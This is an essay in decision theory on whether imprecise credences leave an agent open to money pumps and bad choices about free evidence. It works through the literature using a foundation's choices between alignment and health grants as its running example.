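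Thornley calls a similar but somewhat less strict rule Caprice. Applied to a representor, it forbids a series of choices if another available series is at least as good under every probability function and better under at least one. The agent may choose freely among the remaining series, even if no single function supports all its choices.

Part of this rule requires an agent only to remember its past choices. If it has turned down an option, it should not later settle for anything worse. In the two-swap money pump, the foundation gave up the full alignment grant, so it can't accept the same grant minus a fee, even if it didn't foresee the second offer. In the two-grant case, we have to count the results that each refusal puts out of reach. Refusing Grant A put the certain 5 units out of reach, and ending with nothing is worse than that, so the board has to approve Grant B. If we counted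 only Grant A itself, the rule would let the board refuse Grant B too, because ending with nothing is incomparable with a grant worth between −5 and 12.5.

Remembering past choices doesn't help when the agent's first choice is the mistake. Suppose the foundation holds the alignment grant and can swap it for the health grant, which it could then exchange for the alignment grant plus 1 unit. If it declines the first swap, it misses the extra unit, even though it hasn't yet turned down anything better. Thornley's rule covers this case because it also forbids settling for something worse than what one could reach later. But that part of the rule works only if the foundation knows about the later offer.

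John Wentworth objects that real agents rarely know which offers they will get. Thornley replies that agents can treat uncertain offers as gambles. Suppose there is a 50% chance that swapping to the health grant will lead to the improved alignment grant. The foundation then compares the alignment grant with an even chance of the improved alignment grant or the health grant.

Thornley denies that the foundation has to take the gamble, even though the gamble gives it something better in one case and something incomparable in the other, because a principle that required this would lead to a cycle. In the table, a coin toss determines what each option yields, and every alignment grant listed is incomparable with every health grant.

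| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Health grant | Health | Health |
| First gamble | Health minus 1 | Alignment plus 1 |
| Alignment grant | Alignment | Alignment |
| Second gamble | Alignment minus 1 | Health plus 1 |
| Health grant again | Health | Health |

Each option is better than the next if the coin lands one way and incomparable to it if the coin lands the other way. The principle would therefore require the foundation to prefer each option to the next and, if its preferences were transitive, to prefer the health grant to itself. So a foundation that doesn't know what it will be offered may decline the first swap and miss an improvement. Someone with exact credences can also miss out by not knowing the future, so this problem isn't specific to incomplete preferences.

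### A proof that incomplete preferences need not lead to loss

Sami Petersen turns these ideas into theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its choices never foreseeably leave it worse off, whether by paying for what it already had or by missing a sure gain. The theorems don't require complete preferences, but they do require that no chain of weak preferences that includes a strict one leads back to its starting point.

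Petersen proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which extends one from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). At each point, the agent takes the plans that are still available and acceptable, discards any that were worse than some plan available earlier, and picks freely from the rest. After the board refuses Grant A, it can still fund Grant B or fund nothing, and it has no preference between them. But funding nothing was worse than funding both grants, which was an option in the morning, so the rule requires the board to fund Grant B.

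Petersen proves that agents who follow the rule are invulnerable when they know what each choice leads to, whether they pick a favourite plan afresh at each step or reason backwards from the end. Under uncertainty, the result still holds for agents who reason backwards, but it holds for those who pick a plan afresh only if no event's probability depends on what the agent plans to do after it. For resolute agents, the result follows almost by definition.

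The proofs assume exact credences, so any incompleteness in the agent's preferences comes from its values. The theorem for known outcomes still applies to the two-grant case, because the board learns nothing between its decisions and we can treat the four possible results as fixed outcomes that it ranks incompletely. It is less clear whether the results hold when evidence arrives partway through and changes a range of credences.

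These theorems show that having incomplete preferences doesn't force an agent to follow dominated sequences. They don show that following the rule is rational. The rule makes past options relevant to present choices, and Elga and Gustafsson could object to that even if they accepted every proof.

### Do incomplete preferences become complete?

Another worry is that these policies work only because the agent gradually stops treating its options as incomparable. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto any exchange of toppings. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy below both and David ranks it above both. John therefore vetoes exchanging mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes exchanging anchovy for pepperoni,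 so they can get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

They would do better with a contract. Suppose that, over many evenings, they expect 20 chances to exchange mushroom for anchovy and 40 to exchange anchovy for pepperoni. John agrees to stop vetoing the first kind of exchange, and David agrees to allow a random half of the second. On average, they gain and lose 20 anchovy pizzas, so the net effect is that 20 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group like this, or a single agent with the same preferences, will tend to commit itself to a complete ranking.

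The most important doubt they raise about their own argument is that the agent looks ahead when it signs the contract but not when it trades. Thornley turns this into a dilemma. An agent that looks ahead can follow his version of Caprice and avoid the loss without completing its preferences. An agent that doesn't look ahead won't notice what it missed, so it has no reason to change.

That leaves the case where one party looks ahead and writes the rules for another that doesn't, as a foundation's board might for programme officers who decide on one grant at a time. Even then, Thornley argues, a complete ranking helps only if the board knows something about which series of offers the officers will face. Suppose half the series reward choosing the health grant first, with an improved alignment grant later, and the other half reward choosing the alignment grant first. If an officer chooses the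 alignment grant first with probability q, the chance of missing an improvement is 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 0.5 whatever q is. If 60% of the series reward choosing the health grant first, the board can cut the chance to 0.4 by telling officers always to do so. The officers would have to look ahead to lower it further.

Another of Wentworth's objections applies to agents that do look ahead. In a comment on Petersen's theorems, he writes that the proposed rule "frontloads all the trammelling". Trammelling is Petersen's word for repeated choices shrinking the set of options an agent may choose. According to Wentworth, the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had whatever complete preferences fit that plan.

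Petersen answers with the example of a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat the hay, but that doesn't show that it preferred hay to water or that it had to choose the hay.

Each of them is partly right, as a pair of yearly decisions shows. Suppose that this year the foundation can fund either the plain alignment grant or the health grant plus 1. Next year it can fund either a second alignment grant plus 1 or the plain health grant. Whether an alignment grant helps depends on the same proposition in both years.

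| This year, next year | Total value | Range for p from 0.1 to 0.8 | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, alignment | 31 − 50p | −9 to 26 | below 0.48 |
| Health, alignment | 19 − 25p | −1 to 16.5 | between 0.48 and 0.56 |
| Health, health | 5 | 5 | above 0.56 |
| Alignment, health | 17 − 25p | −3 to 14.5 | never |

The look-back policies permit the first three series and forbid the last, because the last is worse than funding health and then alignment by 2 units under every function. As Wentworth says, an observer who sees any one permitted series can explain it by some exact credence. But no exact credence permits all three, so, as Petersen says, the foundation's freedom at the start differs from that of an agent with complete preferences. Wentworth and Petersen were discussing Thornley's proposal for AI systems that don't resist being shut down, and they disagree partly about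 which of these facts matters for that purpose. For a funder, the question is how much of the freedom remains over a long series of grants.

### A funder with many grants

Suppose a foundation considers many alignment grants of the same size, whose results all depend on whether the programme does net harm. Each grant has a break-even point, the credence in net harm at which its expected value is 0. If p is the credence in net harm, a grant with break-even point t has an expected value of 25(t − p). Grant A's break-even point is 60%, so its expected value is 25(0.6 − p).

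If the foundation funds a grant with a break-even point of 45% and turns down one at 48%, it does 0.75 units worse under every function than if it had done the reverse. To avoid all such losses, it has to fund every grant whose break-even point is above some cut-off and none below it. Each decision narrows the possible cut-offs. Once the foundation has funded a grant at 50% and refused one at 49%, it has to treat all later grants of this kind as if its credence were between 49% and 50%.

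When grants differ in size, Thornley's rule permits more combinations of choices than the single-function rule. Suppose the foundation funds the grant at 45% but refuses one at 48% that is twice as large. No exact credence supports both decisions, so the single-function rule forbids making both. Thornley's rule permits them because no other combination of the two grants is better across the whole range. But this extra freedom may not last. If the foundation then funds a second small grant at 45%, it will have spent as much as the large grant would have cost and done 1.5 units worse under every function.

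Petersen proves that an agent's preferences can never become fully complete in this way, but the proof doesn't cover this foundation. If the agent foresees all its options, or if no new ones appear, repeated choice doesn't close any gaps, in the sense that the agent could have followed any plan that was acceptable at the start. If unexpected options do appear, some gaps may close, but at least as many options stay open to free choice as there are separate classes of comparable options. That second result assumes that comparability is transitive, which it isn't for the clueless foundation. The plain alignment grant is comparable with the same grant plus 8 units. That larger grant is worth at least 3, so it is comparable with the health grant, which is worth 2. But the plain alignment grant and the health grant are incomparable.

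So a foundation that avoids every dominated series may end up acting, on this one question, almost as if it had an exact credence. It can still honestly say that its credence ranges from 10% to 80% and that its evidence never required its cut-off. Another foundation with the same evidence could have started differently and reached a cut-off of 30%. In practice, this is close to what Elga recommends, since he also allows people with the same evidence to have different exact credences. The foundation would keep more freedom if its grants depended on many separate questions, such as whether safety research speeds up AI development and whether it helps authoritarian governments, because a cut-off for one question needn't fix the cut-off for another.

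The policy also depends on good records. A new director who doesn't know that the foundation refused a grant at 49% could fund one at 45% and unknowingly complete a dominated series. A director who does know has to turn down a grant that another foundation with the same evidence but no such refusal on record could make. The Sally objection applies here too, and it is uncomfortable for a funder that cares only about how much good its money does. But if the director ignores the records and judges each grant afresh by maximality, the foundation could fund the worse grant and refuse the better one.

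## Is it irrational to make a series of choices that leaves one worse off for certain?

A foundation that keeps to its plans, or remembers what it has turned down, won't refuse both grants. But Elga must also show that a foundation that does refuse both is irrational, and he admits that he can only ask readers to picture the case and agree. Some critics deny that refusing both is irrational, while others accept that it is but deny that this has any bearing on imprecise credences.

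### Does the claim follow from dominance?

Almost everyone accepts the dominance principle that a rational person doesn't choose an option when another one on offer is certain to be better. Taking both bets is certain to be $5 better than refusing both, but this doesn't establish Elga's claim because, as Chandler points out, nobody offers the bettor a choice between those two results. If she has refused Bet A, she chooses between getting nothing and a gamble that wins $15 or loses $10, and neither is certain to be better than the other. The principle would apply if she could commit herself to both answers at the start. Chandler denies that rationality requires her to have that ability, since rationality doesn't determine which options a person has.

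He also thinks Elga's claim is stronger than our reaction to the case supports. On a more modest principle, refusing both bets is irrational only if the bettor also meets the conditions of his proof about maximin, which mostly concern what she knows about her own credences and later choices. Someone with an exact credence will take at least one bet even without meeting those conditions, so exact credences give more protection than maximin. But Elga hasn't shown that rationality requires the extra protection.

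Chandler doesn't argue that the modest principle is true. If it is true, it favours maximin over maximality, because only maximin satisfies it, but it doesn't count against imprecise credences. That would still be a problem for defenders of cluelessness, who need a rule that lets options be incomparable.

Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argued in 2014 that Elga implicitly relies on principles of rationality that are too strong, including one about how a choice looks in retrospect. Afterward, the board can see that it could have had 5 more units, but it can't identify a decision that it should have made differently. Given that it refused Grant B, making Grant A would have left it with something incomparable to nothing, and the same is true of Grant B given that it refused Grant A. The board can wish that it had changed both decisions, but it has no reason to wish that it had changed only one.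 Refusing both grants is therefore permissible if each choice only has to look acceptable in retrospect on its own. Elga could rule it out by requiring the whole day's choices to look acceptable together, but that requirement is very close to the claim he was supposed to defend.

Isaac Levi accepted the result, since he saw no duty to use the same function for every choice. This answers the charge that the bettor has contradicted herself. But she wanted money and passed up $5, and someone who agrees with Levi still has to explain why rationality didn't require her to secure it.

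### Can a series of choices be irrational at all?

One explanation is that rationality never applies to a series of choices. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, starts from the sense of "ought" that depends on what a person believes. If your friend has a headache and you have good reason to think some pills are painkillers, you ought in this sense to hand them over, even if they are rat poison. Hedden thinks this "ought" is meant to guide people, so it should depend only on their present state of mind and apply only to things they can do now. He concludes that a person's options are the decisions they can make at that moment. In the morning, the board can decide about Grant A, but it can't yet make the afternoon's decision. Refusing both grants is never one of the board's options, so on this view it is neither rational nor irrational.

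*Time-slice rationality* claims that, for purposes of rational evaluation, the relationship between one person at two times isn't importantly different from that between two people. We can see its appeal by offering the two grants to two foundations with exact credences. The first is 80% confident that the alignment programme does net harm, so it refuses Grant A, which it values at −5. The second is 10% confident, so it refuses Grant B, which it values at −7.5. Together they have given up 5 units for certain. But each has the kind of credence that Elga recommends, and his argument doesn't rule out their having the same evidence. The sure loss shows that they failed to coordinate, but it isn't evidence that either has irrational credences.

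The obvious reply is that a single board is much better placed to coordinate, because it has the same credences and aims in the afternoon as in the morning and knows how it voted. Much of what people do would also be impossible if they treated their later selves as strangers. A review of Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* gives the example of finishing a degree, which means choosing a subject and sticking with it for years. Hedden can say that the student has present reasons to continue at each moment, but that seems to leave out part of why the student's behaviour is sensible.

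Other critics look for requirements that cover a stretch of time. In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski defends norms that govern processes such as reasoning. Hedden replies in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* that we can accept such norms as long as they matter only because following them helps people meet requirements that apply at a single time. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends a norm to fill in the details of one's partial plans. That norm would apply to a board that had resolved in the morning to fund at least one of the two proposals, but Elga needs the case where the board had made no plan, and the norm wouldn't apply there.

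If Hedden is right, we need some other explanation of why refusing both bets seems foolish. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, offers one without taking a side on whether diachronic norms exist. Suppose that on a game show you put a $50 voucher in one of two boxes and then choose which box to take home. One box contains a skiing holiday and the other a beach holiday. It seems irrational to put the voucher with the beach holiday because you slightly prefer it, and then change your mind and take the skiing holiday without the voucher.

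Now suppose you don't know which holiday is in which box. There is a five-in-six chance that the one you prefer is in Box B, so you put the voucher there. You then learn that your preferred holiday is in Box A and take that box. You have again missed out on $50, but this time you seem merely unlucky.

Doody thinks the difference is that in the first version, you could have hidden your change of heart by taking the beach holiday. People depend on one another and want to seem like good partners, so they come to want a flattering and plausible story about their own behaviour. We call a series of choices irrational when someone could have kept such a story and didn't. A board that has refused Grant A could still approve Grant B and say it thought the programme would backfire, but it can't say that if it refuses both grants.

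Elga stipulates that his bettor cares only about money, so she has no interest in her story. Doody answers that we shouldn't fully trust our intuitions about such people, because concern for our own reputations influences how we judge them. This suspicion is reasonable, but the account fits the game show better than it fits Elga's case. The contestant couldn't know in advance that the voucher would be wasted, whereas the bettor knows from the start that she can have $5 for certain, so her refusals look foolish even if we think only about the money.

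### Yan's three principles

Yan, in *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice*, takes this reaction seriously and still concludes that we should reject it. He shows that it conflicts with two other principles that are hard to give up:

- Comparative Money Pump Principle: where no risk is involved, it is less rational to make a series of choices that one knows will end worse than another available series than to make one that won't.
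- Sequence-Constituent Principle: if one series of choices is more rational than another, some of the choices in it must be more rational.
- Rationality-Availability Principle: if only the value of the options matters and choosing one of them is more rational, that must be because of a difference in value between the options available now.

Two cases involving the alignment grant and the health grant bring out the conflict.

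| | Options at the start | What the foundation picks | What it can swap for | What it gives up by swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Alignment grant plus 1, or health grant | Health grant | Plain alignment grant | The extra unit on the alignment grant |
| Case 2 | Alignment grant, or health grant plus 1 | Alignment grant | Plain health grant | The extra unit on the health grant |

Swapping leads to a dominated result in both cases, so by the Comparative Money Pump Principle, picking and swapping is less rational than picking and keeping. The two series in each case begin with the same choice, so by the Sequence-Constituent Principle, the difference in rationality must lie in the last choice. Keeping the health grant must then be more rational than swapping it in Case 1, and keeping the alignment grant must be more rational than swapping it in Case 2. But the last choice is between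 the same two plain grants in both cases. By the Rationality-Availability Principle, the health grant would have to compare favourably with the alignment grant in one case and unfavourably in the other, which is impossible.

Someone might give up the Sequence-Constituent Principle and assess a series separately from the choices in it. Yan asks what the foundation should then do at the last step, when either choice is fine taken alone but swapping would complete a bad series. If there is no overall answer, the requirements of rationality conflict. If the assessment of the single choice always takes priority, assessing the series makes no difference. If the assessment of the series takes priority, options that are no longer available affect what the foundation should do, which the Rationality-Availability Principle forbids. However, even if the assessment of the series never decided the last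 choice, the foundation could use it at the start to choose a plan.

Yan thinks giving up the Rationality-Availability Principle looks like the sunk cost fallacy. If someone has dug half a canal, the effort already spent is no reason to finish it. He accepts that the digger may use the past effort to break a tie, but blocking the pump would require that people must take the past into account, not just that they may.

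So Yan rejects the Comparative Money Pump Principle. He compares the foundation to two parents who want exactly the same things for their child but can't rank music lessons against swimming lessons. The first parent chooses one, and the second may then switch the child to a slightly worse version of the other. Suppose the first chooses music and the second switches to the worse swimming lessons. Neither parent can do better by changing only their own choice, so neither is less rational for ending up with this result. Yan thinks the same is true of one person making both choices. He points out that we already accept such results in the prisoner's dilemma, where two rational players betray each other and both do worse than if they had cooperated.

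The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma is weaker than it looks. Each prisoner has a positive reason to betray the other, because betrayal gives a better result whatever the other does. The second parent has no such reason to switch and, knowing what the first parent chose, can see that switching will leave the child with worse swimming lessons than she could have had. Someone who thinks a single person would be irrational to do this will probably say the same about the well-informed pair. Yan gives good reasons to treat the two cases alike, but they don't settle whether we should excuse both or criticise both.

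### Changing one's mind without new evidence

Sarah Moss restricts Elga's claim instead of rejecting it. She thinks people can switch between credences in their range without new evidence. In her 2015 paper *Credal Dilemmas*, she bases this view partly on a comparison with moral dilemmas, in which someone with conflicting duties may act on either of them.

As Mahtani explains, Moss also describes cases that share the structure of the two bets, but where refusing both offers doesn't seem irrational because the person has genuinely changed their mind, typically with time or effort. For example, a board might refuse Grant A in January, spend months arguing about how safety research affects competition between AI developers, and refuse Grant B in June. Mahtani finds this persuasive, but replies that it doesn't apply to Elga's own case, because his bets come in quick succession and concern something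 hardly worth agonising over.

It is hard to see why effort should make this much difference. The months of argument produced no new evidence, and the world loses 5 units whether or not the board agonised. Moss could say that the problem with the quick refusals is that the bettor switched between credences without really reconsidering anything, not the loss itself. The sure loss would then be only a sign that something else may have gone wrong, and a board that has thought hard about its decisions needn't worry about it.

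Mahtani accepts Elga's verdict on the two bets, but she thinks it is a problem for his theory as well as for his opponents, because she considers unstable betting typical of imprecise credences. Suppose a bookmaker offers you two tickets, for 50 and 51 cents, that each pay $1 if it rains in London on a distant date. You buy both at ten o'clock. The wind blows the betting slips away, so the bookmaker cancels the bets. At five past ten he offers you the same tickets, and you refuse both. Mahtani thinks a sensible person might well do this. Yet the same person wouldn't refuse both of Elga's bets, so we need to explain why their betting is consistent in that case when it is normally unstable.

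Exact credences don't explain why refusing both bets is irrational if someone can have them and still bet unstably. That might be possible, for example if a person's credence is some kind of average of how they are disposed to bet. If exact credences do guarantee stable betting, then requiring them makes nearly everyone irrational, because nearly everyone wavers over how much to pay for a ticket on distant weather. Elga could reply that people merely fall short of an ideal. But Mahtani calls refusing both bets irrational in the everyday sense, and she points out that ordinary people avoid it without meeting the ideal. If they can do so with unstable credences, then our reaction to someone who refuses both bets is poor evidence that credences should be exact.

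She thinks rules that apply to a plan or a whole series of choices fit the facts better. Defenders of these rules can say that most of a person's bets are separate decisions and may vary on a whim, while Elga's two bets belong together. But the rules still face Elga's objection that Sally's refusal of Bet A shouldn't affect what she may do about Bet B.

### Treating the range as vague

In *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, Roberts tries to keep Elga's verdict on refusing both bets while avoiding the Sally objection. He treats an imprecise credence as a case of vagueness, like baldness. No exact number of hairs marks where a man stops being bald, but there are many reasonable places to draw the line. On one standard theory of vagueness, a statement is definitely true if it is true wherever we reasonably draw the line, and indeterminate if it is true for some reasonable lines and false for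 others. Roberts treats each function in the representor as one way of making the person's credence exact. He can then keep the ordinary rule that a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected value, although it is often indeterminate which option that is.

The table shows which choices about the two bets are mistakes if we make the bettor's credence in rain exact in different places.

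| Choices | Credence below 40% | Credence between 40% and 60% | Credence above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | Refusing Bet A | Both choices | Refusing Bet B |
| Take only Bet A | None | Refusing Bet B | Both choices |
| Take only Bet B | Both choices | Refusing Bet A | None |
| Take both | Taking Bet B | None | Taking Bet A |

Refusing both bets is the only row with a mistake in every column, so if Sally refuses both, she has definitely made at least one irrational choice, although it is indeterminate which. Whether she should take Bet B depends only on whether her credence is above 40%, and refusing Bet A didn't change her credence. So, as Elga insisted, rationality requires the same thing of her in both situations, though what it requires is indeterminate.

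But this doesn't help Sally decide about Bet B once she has refused Bet A. If she refuses Bet B too, she will definitely have made a mistake. That isn't a reason to accept it, though, because if her credence counts as below 40%, her mistake was refusing Bet A, and accepting Bet B would be another one. Roberts accepts that what rationality requires is sometimes indeterminate. This is a serious limitation for a board that has to vote this afternoon, and the board would still need a policy to avoid losing the 5 units.

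Roberts's reading also changes what cluelessness means. On his view, the foundation's credence is some exact number, but it is indeterminate which. So it is definitely true that the alignment grant is either better than, worse than, or exactly as good as keeping the money, but indeterminate which. Defenders of cluelessness say that none of the three holds. They could adopt Roberts's reading and still say that the evidence doesn't favour funding alignment work, but they would have to stop calling the options incomparable.

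### Is the loss evidence of a fault or only a cost?

Even if refusing both grants is irrational, the fault could lie in how the board handled the series of choices and not in its credences. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, describes a way to condemn being pumped without condemning the preferences that made it possible. Her main examples involve cyclic preferences, like those of the professor who pays the dean $60 to end up with his original contract. She considers a rule that excludes an option if some alternative is preferred both to that option and to everything that option is preferred to. The rule excludes the original contract minus $60, because the original contract without the fee is preferred to it and does just as well against the other contracts. It excludes none of the three contracts without a fee. If we apply the rule to the whole series of offers, the professor must avoid the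 fee but may keep his cyclic preferences.

The same rule works for the two grants. It excludes refusing both, because funding both is better and refusing both is not better than any other available option. It allows the other three results. To follow the rule, the professor sometimes has to turn down a contract he prefers, but the board never has to choose anything it considers worse. Hedden would object that the rule applies to a series, and Thoma agrees that using it this way requires giving up the view that all requirements of rationality apply at a single time.

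Thoma also thinks that preferences aren't the ultimate standard of rational choice. People usually begin with more specific attitudes, such as wanting less pain or more money. They form a preference between whole options only near the end of deliberation, and they can get that step wrong. Someone who preferred the contract with the fee would still be irrational to end up with it, because it is worse in one respect and better in none. On this view, someone whose choices lead to a sure loss has served their own concerns badly, but the loss doesn't show which of their attitudes, if any, was responsible.

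Gustafsson draws the stronger conclusion that rationality requires completeness, and holds that money pumps help to establish this. But being open to exploitation is not the same as being irrational. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, discusses long-standing objections based on the fact that people with cyclic preferences can avoid exploitation without correcting whatever is irrational about those preferences. If people can avoid the loss while their attitudes remain irrational, suffering it may not show that their attitudes are at fault.

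We can look for a fault directly by offering all the results at once. If the professor can choose any of the three contracts, he prefers another to whichever one he picks. His preferences are therefore a problem before any dean makes him an offer, and the pump then makes him lose money because of them. The board has no such problem when it chooses among all the combinations of grants at once. It runs into trouble only when it ignores one decision while making the other, which is much better evidence of a fault in its procedure than in its credences.

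Elga could answer that people with exact credences don't have to plan or keep records to avoid refusing both bets, and it seems suspicious that people with imprecise credences do. But people also need precautions because they forget things or share decisions with others, and nobody concludes from this that their beliefs are irrational. The lost 5 units are a good reason for the board to vote on both grants at the same meeting, but not to tell another donor that the programme is exactly 45% likely to do net harm.

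## Do imprecise credences give bad advice about gathering evidence?

Voting on both grants at one meeting works because the board learns nothing between its two decisions. A foundation that expects new evidence partway through can't merge its choices so easily. Some evidence widens a foundation's range of credences instead of narrowing it, and a foundation that foresees this may have reason to avoid the evidence even if it is free.

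### How a report can widen a credence

Suppose a project has exactly a 50% chance of success. It does 12 units of good if it succeeds and 10 units of harm if it fails, so its expected value is 1 and a foundation should fund it. Let G be an unrelated proposition, such as that a foreign parliament will pass a certain law. The foundation's credence in G runs from 10% to 90%. An evaluator knows whether the project will succeed and whether G is true, and offers a free report only on whether the two answers match, meaning both are yes or both are no.

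Let g be the probability of G on some function in the representor. The probability that the work succeeds and G is true is then 0.5g, and the probability that it fails and G is false is 0.5(1 − g). These add up to 0.5, so a match is 50% likely on every function. If there is a match, the probability of success becomes 0.5g/0.5 = g. If there is a mismatch, it becomes 1 − g.

| | Credence in success | Expected value of funding |
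|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 50% | 1 |
| After a match | 10% to 90% | −7.8 to 9.8 |
| After a mismatch | 10% to 90% | −7.8 to 9.8 |

Philosophers call this dilation. It is strange because the foundation knows in advance that its credence in success will spread over the same wide range whatever the report contains. By contrast, someone with an exact credence of 70% in G knows that their credence in success will move to either 70% or 30%, but can't say which.

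Under maximin, the foundation will keep its money whichever report it receives, because the lowest value of funding is then −7.8. Taking the report is therefore worth 0. Without the report, the foundation would fund the project, which is worth 1, so it would pay up to 1 unit to avoid the report. Elga credits Teddy Seidenfeld with first showing, in 2004, that maximin can require this. The foundation would pay because it looks ahead to its later choice, although looking ahead protects a maximin board in the two-grant case.

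People with exact credences don't have this problem. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of their decisions. Evidence is free in his sense if getting it changes neither the options nor what they are worth. Learning who the murderer is before reading a detective novel isn't free, because it makes the novel less worth reading. Free evidence lets people choose the best option for each case instead of one option for every case, and they can always ignore what they learned. For example, someone whose credence in G is exactly 90% will fund the project after a match and keep the money after a mismatch. That plan is worth 4.9, compared with 1 for funding the project without the report.

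Maximality has a different problem. After either report, funding the project and keeping the money are incomparable, so the foundation may keep the money. But before the report, every function in its representor assigned a value of 1 to funding the project regardless of the report, and 0 to keeping the money regardless. So the foundation may end up following a plan that maximality would have ruled out at the start. This isn't a dominated sequence as defined earlier, because keeping the money turns out better if the project would have failed.

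### Permission to stay ignorant

In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) describe a conflict between three claims: paying to avoid free evidence seems irrational, imprecise credences seem rational, and every plausible rule for acting on imprecise credences sometimes allows people to pay to avoid free evidence. They resolve the conflict by weakening the first claim, requiring only that avoiding free evidence never be the only permissible choice when the evidence is offered. They prove that maximality meets this standard but maximin doesn't.

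We can picture the representor as a committee whose members each have exact credences. By Good's theorem, each member would want the report, or at least not mind it, if she could make the later decision alone. But Bradley and Steele point out that no member controls that decision, so this agreement doesn't show that the report does no harm. A member who is 90% confident of G wants to fund the project only after a match, but the committee might fund it only after a mismatch, which she values at −3.9. She therefore can't be sure that taking the report is better. She can't be sure that it is worse either, since the committee might do exactly what she wants, and this is why maximality always permits taking the report.

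This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because Bradley and Steele's version of maximality permits the foundation to pay as much as 4.9 to avoid the report, far more than maximin would have it pay. Paying 4.9 leaves the same member with −3.9, which is no worse than the outcome she fears.

The proof also depends on treating the later choice as completely open. Suppose the foundation expects that, whichever report it receives, it will toss a fair coin to decide whether to fund the project. Taking the report is then worth 0.5 on every function, and avoiding it is worth 1. Maximality then requires the foundation to avoid the report, even if it must pay a fee of 0.4 to do so. So if an agent can predict its own later choices in this way, maximality can require it to pay to avoid information too.

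Bradley and Steele argue that no rule for imprecise credences does better. Rules like maximin rank all the options but violate independence. Bradley and Steele show how that kind of preference reversal leads an agent who looks ahead to pay to avoid evidence. They would rather give up a complete ranking, since the resulting rule at least permits the agent to learn.

The foundation could avoid the problem by sticking to a plan. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar 2026) distinguishes the value of information on each probability function from its value to someone who follows a particular decision rule. The report is worth between 0 and 3.9 on the individual functions. Under maximin, Iskandar compares the best plan available with the information to the best choice available without it. The foundation can plan to fund the project whatever the report contains, so the report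 is worth 0 to it, not −1. The foundation loses 1 only because it fails to carry out that plan. Iskandar notes that maximality gives no single figure without a further convention for choosing among the plans it permits.

### Is it a mistake to let the credence widen?

Another response is to deny that the foundation's credence in success should change. The report seems to contain nothing about the project itself, so perhaps the credence should stay at 50%.

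James Joyce defended dilation against this kind of objection in 2010. A match is evidence of success if G is probable and of failure if G is improbable. The foundation has no settled view about whether G is probable, so it has no settled view about whether the report is evidence of success or failure. If it kept its credence in success at 50%, it would treat the report as irrelevant, which makes sense only for someone whose credence in G is exactly 50%.

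Bradley and Steele also keep the ordinary way of updating, which is to update each function separately on the new evidence. In their example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin determines which urn a marble will come from. Every marble is equally likely to be drawn, so the chance of black is 50%. If you then learn that the marble will come from the first urn, the chance of black is the share of black marbles in that urn, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. Someone who accepts a range for Ellsberg's urn has little reason to reject a range here.

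This seems a good defence of the wider credence, but it doesn't show that the foundation is wise to act on it. The foundation still has to explain why it turned down a project it was right to favour an hour earlier, when all it has learned since is something it can't interpret.

### The price of staying consistent

Economists have looked for conditions under which an agent with a set of probabilities will later want to carry out the plan it chose at the start. The best-known condition is rectangularity, which Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced in 2003. A representor is rectangular if we can combine any of its credences about what the evidence will be with any of its updated credences for each possible piece of evidence, and always get a function that is already in the representor.

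The foundation's representor fails this test. A function that gives success a probability of 10% after a match gives it 90% after a mismatch. To make the representor rectangular, we would have to add a function that gives 10% in both cases and another that gives 90% in both. The foundation's credence in success would then range from 10% to 90% even before the report. Under maximin, the foundation would keep the money from the start, so it would have no reason to avoid the report. Under maximality, keeping the money would be permissible before and after the report. The foundation's choices would be consistent, but only because it had given up a well-supported credence of 50%.

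Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, objects to enlarging the set this way because the enlarged set can contain beliefs that the agent had already excluded. In one of Lim's examples, a decision-maker is sure that the expected effect of a policy is zero, but the enlarged set includes probability functions on which the expected effect is negative. The more informative the coming study is, the worse approving the policy looks before anyone has seen the results.

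Lim also stresses that rectangularity depends on the order in which information arrives. A foundation that expects no report could keep its credence of 50%, while one that expects the report would need a range from 10% to 90% for the same project. A foundation that was promised the report would therefore have to change its opinion without evidence, as it would under the narrowing proposal that Elga rejected.

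The problem disappears under a condition that Lim calls partially identified ambiguity. Roughly, the agent must have exact credences about everything the evidence could settle and be imprecise only about what it leaves open. The agent's range of credences after one result must also be independent of its range after another. If these conditions hold, applying maximin after the evidence arrives doesn't bring in excluded beliefs, and a more informative study is never worth less than a less informative one. The project case fails the independence requirement because whatever makes success likely after a match makes it unlikely after a mismatch.

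A foundation could meet Lim's condition if it had exact credences about the result of every experiment on alignment techniques, and used ranges only for what each result would mean for the long-term future. This is a demanding requirement for someone who is clueless about alignment. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, propose rules that keep an agent's later choices consistent with its plans, even if it judges by the worst case once it has the data. These rules similarly require the agent to begin with a single probability distribution over the data.

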